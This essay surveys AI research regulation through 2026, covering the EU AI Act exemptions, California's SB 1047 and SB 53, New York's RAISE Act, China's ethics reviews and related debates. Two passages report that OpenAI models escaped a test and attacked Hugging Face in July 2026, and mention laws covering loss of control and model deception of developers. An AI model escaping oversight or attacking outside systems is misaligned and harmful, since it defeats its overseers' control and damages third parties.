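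The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and people as far apart in American politics as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Russell argued that the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense because it asked only for adequate safety measures, though if nobody can meet that condition, the effect is the same as a ban.

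Zeng Yi, who had run the 2021 survey on strong AI, defended the call in an interview with People's Daily, arguing that safety should be the top priority. China Daily published excerpts in English in February 2026 under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The interview is notable because People's Daily is the Communist Party's main newspaper, and Americans often cite China as the reason not to slow down. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that other Chinese experts usually avoid contradicting Party policy, but that most of their warnings appear in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be a trick to make foreigners slow down. Still, an interview is weak evidence of what the government would agree to.

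Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. Jerry Kaplan raised a more precise version of this objection, that no test identifies superintelligence. The statement does define superintelligence by what it can do, but an inspector needs to recognise such a system before it is finished. The statement also doesn't cover human-level AI. A company could obey the prohibition, build a machine as good as its best researchers, and then have thousands of copies work on building more capable AI.

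Scientists may not agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has built and tested it, which the prohibition forbids. They could learn a good deal from weaker systems and mathematical proofs, but the demand for scientific consensus may still be impossible to meet completely. If governments instead allowed one approved laboratory to do the final experiments, whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

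It is also unclear whose support would count. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. In an unrepresentative Chinese survey, Zeng and Sun found that most respondents wanted strong AI to be developed, but did not ask whether it should be proven safe first. If a prohibition can end only with public support, it could therefore lose its justification in one country while most people in another still want it.

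## Which laws now reach AI research itself?

Lawmakers have so far preferred to require documents, tests and reports, rather than the permits for experiments that critics of early rules mostly feared. These duties fall mainly on the few companies that train the largest models, and many begin only when a company releases a model. None of the laws described here forbids developing superintelligence.

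### Principles for a distant technology

The first rules for research towards strong AI were voluntary. In January 2017, AI researchers returned to Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) asks researchers to aim for "beneficial intelligence" instead of "undirected intelligence". It adds that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

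Five of the principles concern the longer term. One is that people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, since experts disagree. Another is that preparation for catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a researcher who thought strong AI very unlikely could sign in good conscience. The strictest principle is that AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It doesn't specify the measures or who would enforce them, which may help explain why more than 5,700 people signed.

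Zeng Yi, who later surveyed Chinese opinion on strong AI, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). Under them, researchers should consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid them". The principles also encourage continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. But they add that the governance of AI "should match its development status", so that it doesn't hinder proper use, a line that opponents of early rules could cite. Encouraging this research is compatible with matching governance to AI's development if one wants to study distant dangers now and make rules later, which was roughly the White House committee's position in 2016.

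Three weeks after the Beijing text, the Chinese government issued its own list, which AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarises as eight "aspirational principles". None of the three lists, from Beijing, the Chinese government and Asilomar, gave officials any power over a laboratory.

### Europe's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding but exempts research in two ways. Article 2(6) excludes AI that its makers develop and put to use solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes all research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but didn't change either exemption. A company can therefore train a model of any size in Europe without asking permission.

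The Act still affects training indirectly. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. If it means to sell the model in Europe, it must also assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout the model's life, including during development. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is the closest Europe comes to a rule that could stop research, but each company decides which risks are acceptable.

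It is less clear what happens when a company uses a model only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The internal use that worries people most is building the next model, and OpenAI has said it wants a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company starts using such a system. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, and paragraph 8 then no longer exempts it.

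The company could then rely only on paragraph 6, so it matters what counts as "scientific". Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps a company improve its next product would not.

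Pistillo's interpretation would close an important gap, but he admits the question is open. The definition refers to a company's own use "in the Union", while the largest American laboratories do most of their work elsewhere. An explanatory passage in the Act also says that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The chemical analogy has limits too, because research can be large and still plainly scientific, as Pistillo notes of the Large Hadron Collider.

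In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If the models were still in development, OpenAI could argue that the research exemption covered the test, at least until they escaped.

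### The researcher who uploads a model

The exemption may protect university researchers less well than large companies. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the exemption doesn't fit how AI researchers work. Scientists routinely publish their code and models alongside a paper, and leading conferences encourage them to. But uploading even a free model can count as putting it on the market, and paragraph 8 applies only before that point.

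A researcher who published a face-recognition system might then have to write a risk management plan, record design choices and maintain the system for as long as people used it. These are roughly the duties of a large company, and few university groups have lawyers. The maximum fines are 15 million euros for breaking the rules on high-risk systems and 35 million for using forbidden methods.

Robertson and Jonas would have given publishing more freedom than dangerous experiments. If Wernick and Meding are right, the Act does nearly the opposite. Under it, a company may train a very dangerous model in private, but a doctoral student may get into trouble for sharing a small one.

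But students probably face less danger than those fines suggest. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and many university uploads are not commercial. Wernick and Meding were also predicting a problem, since the rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when they wrote. The July 2026 amendment postponed those rules for most uses until December 2027, so legislators still have time to write a clear exemption for academic publishing.

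### What European officials can do

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

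According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, officials sent their first formal questions to AI companies on 24 August. By November they were asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They wanted officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

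These powers are considerable, but the strongest restricts sales. If the Commission blocked a model in Europe, its developer could keep training and using it in California.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

California came closer than Europe to regulating the start of training. In August 2024 its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, or from using it for anything except training and testing. Yearly outside audits would have been required from 2026.

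Several opponents said the bill came too early. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and relied on safety guidance that did not yet exist. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown rule would discourage people from building on open models and harm university research. The complaint about missing guidance was reasonable but less damaging than it sounds, because the bill required "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied to new activities without waiting for technical guidance.

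Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing, but he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the threshold, but an odd reason to leave the large models without any rules.

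A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a second bill by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom apparently accepted the threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter. During that year, a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed, with Li among its leaders, recommended more transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener wrote their findings into the new bill.

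### Disclosure in place of permission

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. This definition includes harm that begins before release.

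The law also covers internal use more clearly than the European one does. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. All developers above the threshold must publish a report before they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblowers get legal protection.

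SB 53 does not require anyone to get the state's approval before running an experiment. It kept the whistleblower protections, the incident reports and the written safety plan from SB 1047. It dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and every condition a company had to meet before it could start training.

California's fines are also lower than the EU's. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion as much as $600 million.

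SB 53's definition of an incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test meant to provoke deception. OpenAI's breakout injured nobody and began in a test, so the company would probably not have had to report it under the law.

New York retreated in a similar way. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to replace much of the text with California's, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final law takes effect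 on 1 January 2027 and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, so a company that trains a model there can't avoid the law by selling the model elsewhere.

The amended act still differs from California's in that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets New York's financial regulator write further rules. The power to write rules may be the most important part, because officials can add detail as they learn more without going back to the legislature.

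Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. This is one of the duties that California dropped, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to impose it.

President Trump tried to limit such laws with an executive order in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by decree. By November 2026 New York was registering developers. Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long-term ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Democrats, who won both chambers in the November midterms partly because of voters' worries about AI, may be less willing to try such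 a ban again.

### China's exemption and its ethics reviews

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption is similar to Europe's and arguably clearer.

Separate Chinese rules, in force since December 2023, regulate research directly. An institution whose AI research raises sensitive ethical questions must set up an ethics committee, like those Dai Yibin described. For some projects, outside experts must then review the committee's decision. These include projects to develop algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, or highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that endanger people's safety or health.

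This is much closer to Milton's licenser than anything in California. It also complicates the race objection, because the rival that Americans fear formally requires approval for some AI research. It is harder to judge how much the reviews restrain anyone, since a committee inside the institution that wants to do the work makes the first decision. The rules don't mention strong AI.

Chinese leaders have talked about losing control of AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech, along with a 2025 warning from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI chose these statements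 to show that China might cooperate, and none of them commits the government to limiting research at home.

The table compares the main laws, with SB 1047 included to show what California gave up.

| Law | Before or during training | Use inside the company | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan, security and means of shutdown | Barred if unreasonably dangerous, except for training and tests | Barred if unreasonably dangerous |
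| California SB 53 | Published safety plan | Regular risk summaries to the state | Published report |
| EU AI Act | Notice if a model will pass the threshold | Disputed | Tests and documents; officials can block the model |
| China | Ethics review for some projects | Exempt from the generative AI rules | Security assessment for many public services |

### Two attempts to go further

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates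 thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

Requiring a court's approval is useful because a judge can check the kind of official discretion that Daniel Bernstein fought. But the word "imminent" turns the prematurity objection into a legal test. The government would have to prove that disaster was close, and by then there might be too little time to prevent it. The government would also bear the burden of proof, as Max More would want, even though the company holds most of the evidence.

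On 12 November a group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

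Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they are weak evidence of how large it is. The nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property, as California's unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs, and the harm they most want to prevent hasn't happened. If they won, a judge would be using a law that has nothing to do with AI to impose a halt that no legislature has been willing to pass. Liu Yanhong's worry about laws for imaginary machines doesn't apply, since the plaintiffs are using an old law against existing companies.

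### Who still says it is too early?

People now argue that it is too early to regulate superintelligence, but they rely less on the claim that it is far off. Jerry Kaplan's main argument against a ban is about definition, and Ege Erdil, who thinks it is too early for a pause, gives a much shorter forecast than Ng did. Hochul complained that the RAISE Act was vague, but she made no claim about when dangerous AI would arrive.

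The change is visible at Wei Hui's own university, Fudan in Shanghai. In the report *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat superintelligence as an urgent, real-world issue. They still warn that "excessive regulation risks stifling innovative vitality", and note that Chinese jurists are exploring flexible laws that state aims but impose few penalties. They also propose a kind of ethical contract between people and machines, in which software would detect conflicts, suspend them and leave the final decision to humans.

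The evidence in the Fudan report is uneven. Yang and colleagues support their claim that AGI is near with predictions by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both of whom are trying to build it. Their main example of the new kind of risk is a man who killed himself after forming an emotional bond with Google's Gemini chatbot. This serious harm came from a system well short of superintelligence, and product rules could address it. They also list value alignment among the problems that engineers can solve and that are unlikely to cause a social crisis, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that superintelligence threatens human existence.

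Critics of the existing laws complain most about their cost. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected in 2025 that SB 53 regulates how companies develop AI, which could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the largest firms. But the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, which answers much of his objection. The largest companies had already published safety policies voluntarily, so writing another probably costs them little. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice in 2025 because it thought the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. Wernick and Meding counted roughly 50 pages of requirements in a draft of that code. These complaints are about paperwork and uncertainty, and none includes an example of an experiment that a laboratory cancelled.

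The best recent evidence that lawmakers can act too soon comes from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the standards weren't ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the resulting delay and warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause. But governments have regulated hiring and credit for decades. The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models took effect on time, even though legislators had added them late and with much less experience to guide them.
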